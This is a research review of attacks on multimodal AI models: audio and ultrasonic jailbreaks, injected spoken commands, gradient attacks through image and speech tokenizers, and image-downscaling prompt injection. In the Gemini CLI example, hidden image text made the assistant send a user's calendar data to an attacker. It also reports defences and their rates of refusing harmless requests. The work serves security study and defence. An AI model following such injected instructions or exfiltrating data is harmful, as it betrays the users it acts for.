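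This is more likely a flaw in the language model's safety training than in the encoder. The model's harmful answers were substantial, so it had evidently understood the words, and a speech encoder is supposed to pass on tone as well. Safety training probably taught the language model to refuse requests in a neutral tone but didn't cover other tones. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) offers a related explanation, that models treat emotion in a voice as a sign of what the speaker intends. A cascade should be largely immune, because its language model would receive nearly the same transcript whatever the tone.

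*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared changes of wording, voice and signal in one test with ten open models and 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rates, in per cent, with no defence and with each of two defences. VoiceShield is a Whisper-based filter that screens the audio before the model processes it, and the defensive prompt is a written instruction to the model.

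| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Explicit jailbreak, spoken | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing, spoken | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Best of many voices and accents | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Best of many signal changes | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The attacks in the "best of many" rows count as successful if any version works, which gives them an advantage over a single spoken prompt. Narrative framing ranks second with only one query, so it is more dangerous than its rank suggests. VoiceShield almost eliminated explicit jailbreaks but barely reduced attacks that change the voice. The defensive prompt made every attack less successful, but it also led to refusals of nearly half of all harmless requests.

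Feng and colleagues did not include noise computed from an encoder, and Ziv and colleagues measured mishearing rather than jailbreaks. A fair test for the weakest link requires comparing the two routes into speech models with the same goal, so no one has yet run such a test.

### Attacks played through the air

Ziv and colleagues added their noise to digital files. When an attacker instead plays a sound near somebody's phone, the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone may each spoil a finely tuned pattern. To deal with this, Chen, Song and colleagues simulated the echoes of many rooms while computing their attack through complete open models. Played through the air, the attack succeeded 88% of the time when the attacker controlled the whole prompt, and 70% of the time when the attacker could only play a sound after the user had finished speaking.

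Chen, Song and colleagues also tried their recordings on GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights they did not have. The model resisted attackers who controlled the whole prompt, but sounds added after a user's own words worked 13% to 34% of the time. Optimised audio can therefore transfer to a commercial system, though it works far less reliably there than on the open models.

Spoken words survive playback more easily, and an attacker can make them inaudible. Ling and colleagues converted spoken jailbreaks into sound too high for people to hear. A microphone doesn't respond to such sound in exact proportion, and the distortion recreates the original speech inside the device. In a listening test, 32 people could not tell recordings with a hidden jailbreak from recordings without one. The researchers ran the recovered speech through a speech recogniser and gave the text to Grok-4, a commercial model, which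 did not refuse in 78% of cases with the loudspeaker one metre away and 76% at four metres.

This attack exploits the microphone and the language model. The recogniser between them only transcribes the speech that the microphone has recreated. The attack's success also depended mostly on the wording of the prompts. When Ling and colleagues removed the template that structured them, the share of answers without a refusal fell from 78% to 18%. A more robust encoder would not help, but a microphone that filtered out high frequencies before they caused distortion might.

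Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied attacks in which a third party plays spoken commands while someone else is talking to an assistant. They tested 11 models with 10 ways of making the commands hard for people to notice or understand, and used simulated tools to record what each model tried to do. On average, the models followed the injected command 49% of the time, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro.

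The researchers suggest that better audio encoders make advanced models more sensitive to such commands, but their results only weakly support this. Without an attack, Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of users' instructions and Flash-Lite only 42%, so Flash-Lite may be worse at following any instruction. Qwen3-Omni-Flash carried out 93.5% of users' instructions but followed injected commands just 45% of the time. It evidently recognizes speech well enough, so something else must explain its lower rate. Liu and colleagues did not test the encoders separately from the language models.

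The attack also worked outside the simulation, though less well when the loudspeaker was at an angle to the microphone. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, the average success rate was 69% when the loudspeaker pointed straight at the microphone and 28% when it was at a right angle. On a commercial phone with the Doubao assistant, inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time while volunteers were speaking to it. In one demonstration, the assistant shared the user's location with the attacker.

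As a defence, Liu and colleagues separate the voices in a recording before the model hears it, and block the input if a second speaker seems to be saying something meaningful. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, this worked better than warnings in the prompt. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless instructions when the background noise came from a street, bus, station or park, but 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking.

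## Image tokenizers in models trained on all modalities together

The encoders in LLaVA and Qwen2-Audio pass continuous vectors to the language model, so an attacker can shift those vectors by tiny amounts in any direction. Some models trained on all modalities together instead use an image tokenizer, which turns a picture into discrete tokens, much like those of a text. Using discrete tokens should remove the vulnerability if it comes only from the vectors being continuous.

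### Snapping to the nearest codebook entry

An image tokenizer still begins with an encoder that turns the picture into a list of vectors. Vector quantisation then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that the tokenizer learned in training. The language model receives only the tokens that stand for the chosen entries. Chameleon, a family of open models from Meta, represents every image as 1,024 such tokens.

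Suppose each vector has two numbers and the codebook has three entries, A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4). For one part of a picture, the encoder outputs (1.5, 1). Its distance is about 1.8 from A, 2.7 from B and 3.4 from C, so the tokenizer chooses A. If an attacker moves the vector to (1.9, 1), A is still the nearest entry and the language model receives the same token. At (2.1, 1), B is slightly nearer than A, so the tokenizer chooses B. The quantised vector then changes by 4, although the attacker has moved the encoder's output by only 0.6.

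Quantisation therefore erases some small changes and enlarges others. How much it protects a model depends on how far the attacker can move the vectors relative to their usual distance from a boundary.

Quantisation also interferes with gradients. Between boundaries the output doesn't change, so the gradient is zero, and at a boundary the output jumps, so there is no gradient. An attacker who backpropagates from the answer to the pixels therefore gets no useful gradient through this step. An attacker who targets the encoder's vectors before quantisation avoids the step entirely.

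### Gradient attacks on Chameleon

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to Chameleon-7B to train a small network that smoothly approximates the quantisation step. They then computed gradients through this stand-in, since the quantisation step itself doesn't provide them. They tried a vector stand-in, which feeds continuous vectors straight into the language model, and a token stand-in, which produces a weighted mixture of the model's real tokens.

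They made a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with no limit on how much the image could change. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model gave an unsafe answer. Optimised text doesn't pass through the image tokenizer, so it has only one result.

| Attack | Stand-in left in the model | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image made with the vector stand-in | 70.0 | 0.0 |
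| Image made with the token stand-in | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| Optimised text | – | 63.8 |
| No attack | – | 2.5 |

With the real tokenizer in place, text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks, by 16 percentage points, though Rando and colleagues estimated that they took more than two and a half times the computation. The researchers' conclusion that images outperform text is based on comparing the text result with the rates in the left-hand column, which come from a modified model that nobody would deploy.

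The fall from 70% to zero shows that quantisation can block an attack completely. The vector stand-in allows vectors between codebook entries, which the real tokenizer never produces, and the attack evidently came to depend on them. But quantisation doesn't stop an attacker from finding a harmful combination of real tokens, and nearly half of the images made with the token stand-in produced one.

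The 47.5% success rate is probably not the limit either. Changing one setting of the token stand-in moved the success rate with the real tokenizer between 0% and 47.5%, so the result depends heavily on how well the attacker approximates the missing step. Similarly, Vicuna looked robust in 2023 because the text attacks used against it were weak. Quantisation made jailbreak images harder to find in Chameleon, but not necessarily rare.

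The images did not work on the larger Chameleon-30B or on a LLaVA model, which is typical of early jailbreak images. This is weak evidence about transfer, though, because the images made with the vector stand-in didn't work even on Chameleon-7B once the real tokenizer was restored. Optimised text raised LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 8.8% to as much as 41.3%.

### A text-only defence that also stopped images

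Rando and colleagues then tested circuit breakers, a defence that uses extra training to disrupt the language model's internal vectors when it begins to produce harmful content, so that it cannot continue. The training used only text and did not change the image tokenizer.

The researchers computed new attacks on the protected model. The success rate fell from 71.3% to 0% for attacks using the token stand-in, from 70.0% to 3.8% for those using the vector stand-in, and from 63.8% to 10.0% for text attacks. Single images meant to work on many requests succeeded at most 10.0% of the time. These tests left the stand-ins in the model, which gives the attacker more freedom than the real tokenizer would, so quantisation can't explain the low rates.

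This suggests that some protection against jailbreaks can be built into the backbone. A harmful answer has to come from the language model whether the attack arrives as text or as an image, so a defence there can cover both. However, the protected model often wrote gibberish, which the researchers did not count as a success. Under attack with the token stand-in, it refused 66% of requests, and the remaining third or so of its responses were not harmful.

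Circuit breakers have since done badly against stronger attacks on text models. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, optimised the vectors entering two protected language models and got harmful answers to every request, although the defence's developers had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for this kind of attack. Part of the increase came from giving the attacker 20 answers per request; without that, the rates were 52% and 57%. Schwinn and Geisler call this access unrealistically strong for closed models, and nobody can set those vectors freely by uploading a picture. But Rando and colleagues had nearly the same freedom with the vector stand-in, so a better attack would probably have raised their 3.8% considerably.

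Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, later reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using only text adapted to the defence. Neither of these studies used images, but a malicious user who can defeat the defence with text doesn't need one. The Chameleon result is therefore good evidence that a defence in the backbone can carry over from text to images, but poor evidence that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

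### Attacking the tokenizer by itself

Rando and colleagues worked backwards from the language model's answer. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) also tried an attack that takes less compute, like that of Mei and colleagues. It disrupts the encoder's vectors before quantisation and requires neither the codebook nor the language model. They tested it on a model that combines the image tokenizer UniTok with the language model Llama 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

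| Test | Clean images | Attack on the tokenizer only | Attack through the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (VQAv2) | 73.2 | 38.1 | 8.5 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 59.6 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| Questions about objects and their relations (GQA) | 68.0 | 41.8 | 10.0 |

The tokenizer-only attack removed 48% of the VQAv2 score. With the same budget, the attack by Mei and colleagues on the continuous CLIP encoder removed an average of 45% of the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. The comparison is rough because the models and attacks differ, but it shows no sign that discrete tokens helped defend the model.

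The attack through the whole model did much more damage, partly because some versions of it force the model to give a fixed, useless answer, which the tokenizer-only attack cannot do. When the tokenizer-only attack scrambles the tokens, the model can still guess from the question, and its accuracy on VQAv2 was still 30.6% even at 16/255.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many tokens changed in FuseLIP, a model built on the tokenizer TiTok. At 4/255, even attacks that failed to make FuseLIP misclassify an image changed, on average, about 125 of the 128 tokens TiTok uses to represent it. The share of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of harm, presumably because many codebook entries have nearly the same effect on the model.

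Tokenizers of this kind come with a decoder that can rebuild a picture from its tokens, so researchers can see where an attack takes effect, which is rarely possible. An attack on UniTok's encoder, meant to make one picture resemble another, gave the rebuilt picture features of the target. An attack on a complete classifier built on UniTok made it choose the wrong label, but the rebuilt picture still looked like the original. The tokens must still have contained most of the scene, so the second attack exploited the way the classifier used them. These are only a few examples, reported without success rates, but they show that an attack can enter through the tokenizer and cause errors in a later part of the model.

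Retraining the tokenizer's encoder on attacked images, with everything else frozen, raised VQAv2 accuracy under the whole-model attack from 8.5% to 46.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 73.2% to 62.7%. Retraining TiTok's encoder in the same way reduced the average number of tokens changed by the tokenizer-only attack at 4/255 to zero. Quantisation can therefore remove a perturbation completely if the encoder keeps its output vectors away from the quantisation boundaries.

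### Tokenizers for speech and text

Speech tokenizers quantise in the same way, and optimised noise disrupts them too. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) computed noise using several public speech networks at once. The noise changed 99.88% of the tokens from one of these networks, S3Tokenizer, while random noise of equal energy changed 56%.

The more useful result is about StableToken, a tokenizer designed to withstand noise. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise spoken commands from StableToken's output, once using the vectors before quantisation and once using the vectors after it.

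| StableToken's output | Clean speech | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| After quantisation | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |

The score under attack was seven points lower after quantisation than before it, when it should have been higher if quantisation filtered out the attack. Quantisation also lowered the score on clean speech by nearly six points. This is the most direct comparison available, but it covers one tokenizer and one task, because the researchers tested the others only before quantisation. StableToken's near-immunity to random noise also did not indicate how it would perform against noise designed to mislead it.

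Zhang and colleagues then trained a hardened tokenizer, ROSETok, partly on examples of their own attack. It scored 77.9 under attack and 92.7 on clean speech. The attack noise was computed on other networks, so noise computed on ROSETok itself may lower its score further. Their results on complete speech models are less relevant to quantisation. For instance, Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 3% to 97%, but its encoder outputs continuous vectors and started from Whisper, one of the networks on which they computed the noise. All of these tests measured mishearing rather than jailbreaks.

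A coarser codebook might protect better because, with fewer entries, each one covers a larger region. This may be why SpeechGPT, with its small vocabulary, resisted prompt injections. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) examined a related idea, in which a codec compresses a recording into discrete codes before a speech recogniser processes it. It reports that the level of compression that looked safest depended on the attack used. A coarse codebook can obstruct the attacker's gradients without removing the weakness, so testing with a single attack can't show whether a tokenizer is robust or just hard to optimise against.

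Text tokenizers have a different kind of weakness. Common ones such as byte-pair encoding don't rely on a deep network, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out. They split text according to fixed rules, so an attacker has no encoder to mislead and can't change a letter by an invisible amount. An attacker can still change the tokens by changing the spelling or spacing. Schwinn and Geisler mention that testers got past circuit breakers with manual changes of this sort, but that doesn't establish whether the tokenizer or the safety training was at fault.

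### Models with no separate encoder

Other developers have removed the encoder without adding a tokenizer. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) names Fuyu, EVE and SOLO as early examples, and Google's Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling as recent large ones. Gemma 4 12B cuts an image into 48-by-48-pixel squares and converts each to a vector with a single matrix, and the language model does the rest of the processing.

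Models without separate encoders still do an encoder's work, however. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) processed text, images and sound separately through the early layers of Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, and only then combined them. On questions that require both a picture and a recording, accuracy stayed about the same as long as they combined the modalities by layer 12. Combining them later reduced accuracy, in Gemma's case to the level of guessing. Roughly the first quarter of each model therefore behaves like a set of encoders that share weights.

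Chameleon has a tokenizer, but its early layers also do part of an encoder's job. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) trained simple classifiers to name the object in a picture from the vectors at each layer. In Qwen3-VL, which has a separate encoder, the classifiers were right 94% of the time at the language model's input. In Chameleon, their accuracy was low at the input and peaked at layer 8. Adding strong random noise to the image vectors in any of the first eight layers reduced Chameleon's accuracy on questions about the picture to what it would get by always choosing the more common answer. By layer 11, the same noise did no harm, because the information had moved out of the image vectors. A successful attack on Chameleon may therefore exploit layers that belong to the backbone.

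Removing the encoder may make little difference to an attacker who has the weights. Gemma 4 12B takes in pixels without quantising them, so the attacker can compute gradients all the way back to the image. The attacker could also treat the first 12 layers as an encoder and try to disrupt their output, as Mei and colleagues did with CLIP. An attacker without the weights no longer has a public encoder that exactly matches the target. But Harwath and colleagues found that these first layers represent speech much as public encoders do, capturing first sounds and then words. Attacks computed on several public encoders also already work on models whose encoders are secret.

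These are predictions. Harwath and colleagues tested no attacks, Ogata and Nakashima used random noise inside the model, and no adversarial test of Gemma 4 12B or Inkling seems to be public yet. Related security research covers other threats. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) is about private information leaking from encoder-free models. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) is about models that use one vocabulary for all modalities. In the attack it covers, someone tampers with training so that a hidden trigger produces matching malicious output in several modalities.

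A good test would attack otherwise similar models that take in images in different ways, such as those Brown and colleagues trained with a pretrained encoder, a new encoder or no encoder. Researchers could add a version with a tokenizer, then attack all four versions both through the complete model and through their early stages alone. This would separate the effect of quantisation from the effect of sharing a public encoder.

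## Instructions hidden by image downscaling

Ordinary code usually resizes a picture before any network in a multimodal model receives it. If resizing changes what the picture shows, the model can respond to something the user never saw, even when the encoder processes its input perfectly. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits used this to attack Google's Gemini and other products. The attack images looked harmless at full size, but readable instructions appeared when the products automatically shrank them.

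### The calendar demonstration

The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that lets software act on a user's other accounts, such as a calendar or email. A user then uploaded an image that looked harmless, but the shrunken version contained instructions. Gemini followed them and used Zapier to send the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI did not ask the user to confirm this, and it showed no preview of the image the model received.

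Gemini CLI did not ask for confirmation because Trail of Bits had applied the default configuration for Zapier's server, which sets the "trust" option to true and allows every action on that server to run without approval. Gemini CLI's own default is false, according to its documentation as of August 2026, so the program asks for approval unless a user or a supplied configuration changes the setting.

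The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark (another company's AI product), and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model read the small one. Trail of Bits worked out how each product resized images, then adapted its attack images to match. It gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Neither its account nor SecurityWeek's news report on the findings, *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, mentions a response from Google or a later fix.

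### Why shrinking can change a picture

To shrink an image, software computes each new pixel from some of the old ones. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies just one. When it shrinks an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to a quarter of its width and height, it reads about 262,000 of the 4.2 million pixels, or one in sixteen. The remaining pixels make up most of what a person sees in the original image but don't affect what the model receives.

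Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a general limit. Let β be the factor by which each side shrinks, and σ the width, in old pixels, of the window from which the method computes each new pixel. For a square image, the share r of old pixels that can affect the result satisfies

r ≤ σ² / β².

For nearest-neighbour resizing, σ is 1, so a fourfold reduction gives 1/16. The table applies the formula to the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in two common image libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow.

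| Method | Window width | Largest share used, fourfold | Largest share used, eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Area averaging | β | 100% | 100% |

Bilinear and bicubic resizing both compute weighted averages, in which pixels near the centre of the window count for more. At a fourfold reduction, a bicubic window can cover every pixel while a minority of them still largely determine the result. Area averaging gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose a block of sixteen pixels has fifteen white pixels (value 255) and one black pixel (value 0). If nearest-neighbour resizing samples the black pixel, the new pixel is black, whereas area averaging makes it 239, a very light grey. Area averaging produces black only if all sixteen pixels are black, which a person looking at the original would also see.

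Resizing methods with the same name can work differently in different libraries. Pillow, another common library, widens its bilinear and bicubic windows as the reduction gets larger, so they always cover the whole image. The resizing code can therefore make one product more exposed than another with the same encoder, or give products with different encoders the same weakness.

### Attacks and defences before language models

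Xiao, Chen and colleagues demonstrated scaling attacks on image classifiers in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), six years before Trail of Bits attacked Gemini. One image looked like a sheep to a person but became a wolf when software shrank it. Baidu's commercial recognition service labelled it a grey wolf with 94% confidence. The researchers also fooled services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent without being told how those services resized images, because there are few common resizing methods and an attacker can try them all.

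Baidu's classifier correctly classified the picture that reached it, which showed a wolf. Quiring and colleagues point out that such an attack would succeed even against a network completely robust to adversarial perturbations.

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 pairs of photographs. It almost always made the classifier process the hidden picture, but whether people noticed depended on the software. In a study with 36 participants, people missed most of the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow when the reduction was more than fivefold. They always spotted the hidden picture in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. The researchers also designed new attacks against area averaging, which still controlled what the classifier processed but had to overwrite so much of the original that the hidden picture was always visible.

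Their other main defence works with any resizing method. It replaces each pixel the software will read with the median of the surrounding pixels that it won't read. With this defence, the classifier gave its original answer for at least 99.6% of the attacked images and about 99% of ordinary ones. An attacker who knew about the defence had to change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood before the attack began to work, and changing even 20% left obvious traces.

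Later work tried to detect attacks instead. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection when the attacker replaces the whole shrunken image, even if the attacker adapts to the detector. It also reports strong detection when the attacker changes only a small part of it. This second case is closer to prompt injection, since a written instruction may take up only a corner of a picture.

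Good defences against this kind of attack were therefore public five years before the calendar demonstration. But Trail of Bits advises developers not to rely on a safer resizing method, because scaling attacks are not limited to the three methods it exploited. It recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images rather than shrinking them, and showing users a preview of what the model will receive.

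### Words that survive averaging

A newer attack supports that caution. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to embed words in the broad pattern of textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. At full size, the fine detail tends to keep a model from detecting the words, and shrinking the image removes that detail. The attack doesn't depend on which pixels the downscaling software uses, so the words remain even if the software averages all of them.

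The researchers showed 300 of these images to four commercial models at 512 by 512 pixels and again after shrinking them. An image counted as a success if the model's description included the hidden text only at the smaller size. At 64 by 64 pixels, the average success rate was 58.75%. It fell to 17.7% at 128 pixels, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336, the size that LLaVA-1.5 uses. The attack therefore mainly threatens systems that shrink images drastically. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the models missed the words at full size, not that people would.

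In a separate test on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67% with either area averaging or a median filter. A more effective defence, a detector called ScaleGuard, compares the text readable at full size with the text in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if words consistently appear only in the small ones. It reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 test images and rejected none of 70 harmless images. Against a version of the attack adapted to the detector, it reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. ScaleGuard has to read every image ten times.

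The adaptation was a single round, and a persistent attacker would run more. *Chameleon* (2025), a scaling-attack paper unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, reports that attacks succeeded 84.5% of the time when the attacker kept refining the image based on the target's responses, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

### Which repair would have stopped the incident

The calendar demonstration depended on three faults. Gemini received a picture that the user had not seen, it treated text in the picture as a command, and Gemini CLI let it act on that command without approval. Fixing any one fault could have stopped the attack, but some fixes would also stop a much wider range of attacks.

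Restoring the approval step would have been the easiest defence, since it only required changing a setting. The user would have seen a request to send calendar data to an unfamiliar address and could have refused. This works however the instruction reached the model, but it relies on the user reading the request, and people who approve many requests a day may stop reading them. Trail of Bits considers restrictions of this kind the strongest defence and says that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without explicit confirmation.

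Showing the user and the model the same picture would also have defeated this particular image. If the system had used area averaging or had not resized the image, the attacker would have had to leave the instructions visible at full size. A preview of the downscaled image would have given the user a chance to notice them. But these fixes help only if someone looks at the picture, and an agent that browses the web by itself opens many images its user never sees.

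The attack would have failed, even with approvals switched off, if Gemini had treated the words in the picture as content to describe, not instructions to follow. Reading an instruction and acting on it are separate steps. When Zhao and colleagues placed their images on web pages, an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.7% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4.0%. For GPT-4o the figures were 30.3% and 3.7%. The rates of harmful action also depend on the agents' tools and on what the pages allowed the agents to do, so the low rates do not necessarily show that the language models were cautious.

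A more robust encoder would have made no difference, because the downscaled image that Gemini's vision system received did contain the words. A system that couldn't read them couldn't read a receipt or a street sign either. The encoder therefore fails the repair test in this case. The faults are in the resizing code before it and in the language model and application after it.

### Instructions in plain view

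Downscaling only conceals the instruction from people who see the full-size image. The model receives the same small image it would if the attacker had posted that image openly, so a hidden instruction should work no better than a visible one. Hiding the instruction is therefore useful only if the attacker expects someone to look at the image.

Zhu (2025) reports in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* that writing visible text into images is particularly effective against large models and has advantages over gradient-based attacks, including that it needs little computing power. Products were still vulnerable to instructions in image files in 2026, when Sood (2026) reported in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that an apparently harmless image file could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

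Anthropic publishes some of the best current measurements of prompt injection success rates when it releases a model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always succeed, so some test cases must have been far harder to attack than others.

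Agents that operate graphical interfaces usually work from screenshots, so they receive on-screen text as an image. This may partly explain the difference from the coding environment, but the two settings also differ in what an attacker can show the model and what the model can do in response.

Later models have done much better. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These tests differ from the one on Opus 4.6, so the size of the improvement since that model can't be calculated from these figures. The tests also don't separate instructions in images from instructions in ordinary text. To find out whether images are the easier route for attackers, a developer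 would have to give the same agent the same instructions in both forms.

### Similar mismatches in sound, video and text

Sound can change in the same way when software reduces the number of samples per second. Qwen2-Audio's preprocessing converts recordings to 16,000 samples per second, a rate that can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. If software kept every third sample of a recording made at 48,000 samples per second, a 15,000 hertz tone, which many older people can't hear, would become an easily audible 1,000 hertz tone. Proper resampling software prevents this by filtering out the high frequencies first, much as area averaging does for images, so the risk comes from software that filters badly or not at all.

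The summary of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk by the researchers behind the Gemini attack, lists audio transformations among the preprocessing steps that can carry prompt injections. It also lists dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, but gives no success rates for either. Xiao and colleagues cite an early example of a related attack, inaudible voice commands: DolphinAttack used ultrasound to control assistants such as Siri. In such attacks, the microphone changes the signal before any resampling.

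Video models often receive only some of a video's frames. A system that takes one frame per second from a video with 30 frames per second reads one frame in 30. That is a smaller share than in nearest-neighbour resizing, which reads one pixel in 16 when it shrinks each side of an image fourfold. A viewer might barely notice a frame that the model reads, and the model would miss anything that happened between its frames. These gaps follow from the sampling rate, but only tests on real systems could show how easily an attacker can exploit them. Choosing frames at unpredictable moments should make an attack harder, but the model would still receive only some of the frames shown to the viewer.

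Typed text can have the same problem. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) records an attack on Gemini that hides commands in characters that people can't see but the model can read. Google said it would not fix the flaw. Typed text doesn't pass through a modality encoder, so a model can receive content that a person can't see even in a text-only system.

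## Safety training lost at the connection between encoder and language model

Hidden instructions depend on what the image contains, but some models also become less safe when the attached image is blank. They answer openly typed harmful requests that they would refuse as text alone. A blank image gives the encoder nothing to misperceive, so the fault must lie in how the language model handles the encoder's vectors.

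### Harmful answers with a blank image

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, measured this with 750 harmful requests about violence, financial crime, privacy, self-harm and animal abuse. They gave each request to the original language model, and to the multimodal model built from it three times, with no image, with a blank image and with a photograph related to the harm. A separate model, trained on human safety judgements, decided which answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

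| Model | Language model alone | Multimodal model, no image | Blank image | Related photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 1.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

Without an image, LLaVA-1.5 was about as safe as its language model, Vicuna, so the multimodal training had not removed its refusals. Adding a blank image doubled the rate of harmful answers. GPT-4V was the only model that a blank image did not make less safe.

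The size of the effect depends heavily on the requests and the judge. For the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports an increase from 15% to 34% on 100 requests, while *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports an increase from 1.9% to 56.9% on the 1,110 requests in VLSafe. In the latter study, replacing each request's original picture with a written caption gave a rate of only 5.5%, compared with 61.5% for the picture itself. The caption supplied much of the same extra content, so that content was not the problem.

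Li, Guo and colleagues suspected that training on images damages a language model's refusals, and that changing more of its weights does more damage. MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4 both use Llama 2, but only MiniGPT-4's developers left Llama 2's weights unchanged, and MiniGPT-4 lost much less safety. The two models differ in other ways, so a closer comparison is between two versions of LLaVA-1.5, one with all of Vicuna's weights retrained and one with only a small set of added weights. With a blank image, the rate was 54.1% for the fully retrained version and 51.7% for the other. MiniGPT-4's rate rose from 2.8% to 8.8% even though its language model was unchanged, so retraining may worsen the loss but isn't necessary for it.

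### The modality gap

Liu and colleagues propose a different cause. The encoder and the language model were trained separately, so image vectors tend to lie in a different region from vectors for text with the same meaning, a distance called the modality gap. The language model learned to refuse harmful requests by training only on text, and an attached image moves its internal state away from the region where it learned to refuse.

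They looked for such a shift by recording the model's internal vector at the last token of each input and reducing it to two dimensions. Inputs with images formed a separate cluster from text-only inputs, even when the image was blank or covered in noise. In a similar plot in *VLM-GUARD*, harmful and harmless requests were largely separate without an image but overlapped when a blank image was added.

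The effect of a shift on safety depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a language model's internal state consists of two numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first is above 3. A typed harmful request produces (4, 1), so the model refuses. If a blank image adds (−2, 5), the state becomes (2, 6) and the model answers. If the image instead adds (0, 10), the state moves almost twice as far, but the model still refuses. If the image adds (2, 5), the model refuses more readily than before and might also refuse some harmless requests.

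### Shifting the vectors back

Liu, Shang and colleagues tried to reverse the shift while the model runs, without retraining it. Their method replaces the internal vector h_image, which the model computes for a request and its picture, with

h_image + α(h_text − h_blank),

where h_text is the vector for the request alone, h_blank is the vector for the request with a meaningless image, and α sets the strength of the correction. In the example, h_text is (4, 1) and h_blank is (2, 6), so the correction is (2, −5) when α is 1. If a street photograph had produced (2.5, 7), the corrected state would be (4.5, 2) and the model would refuse again. The correction removes what any image adds and should leave most of what this particular photograph adds.

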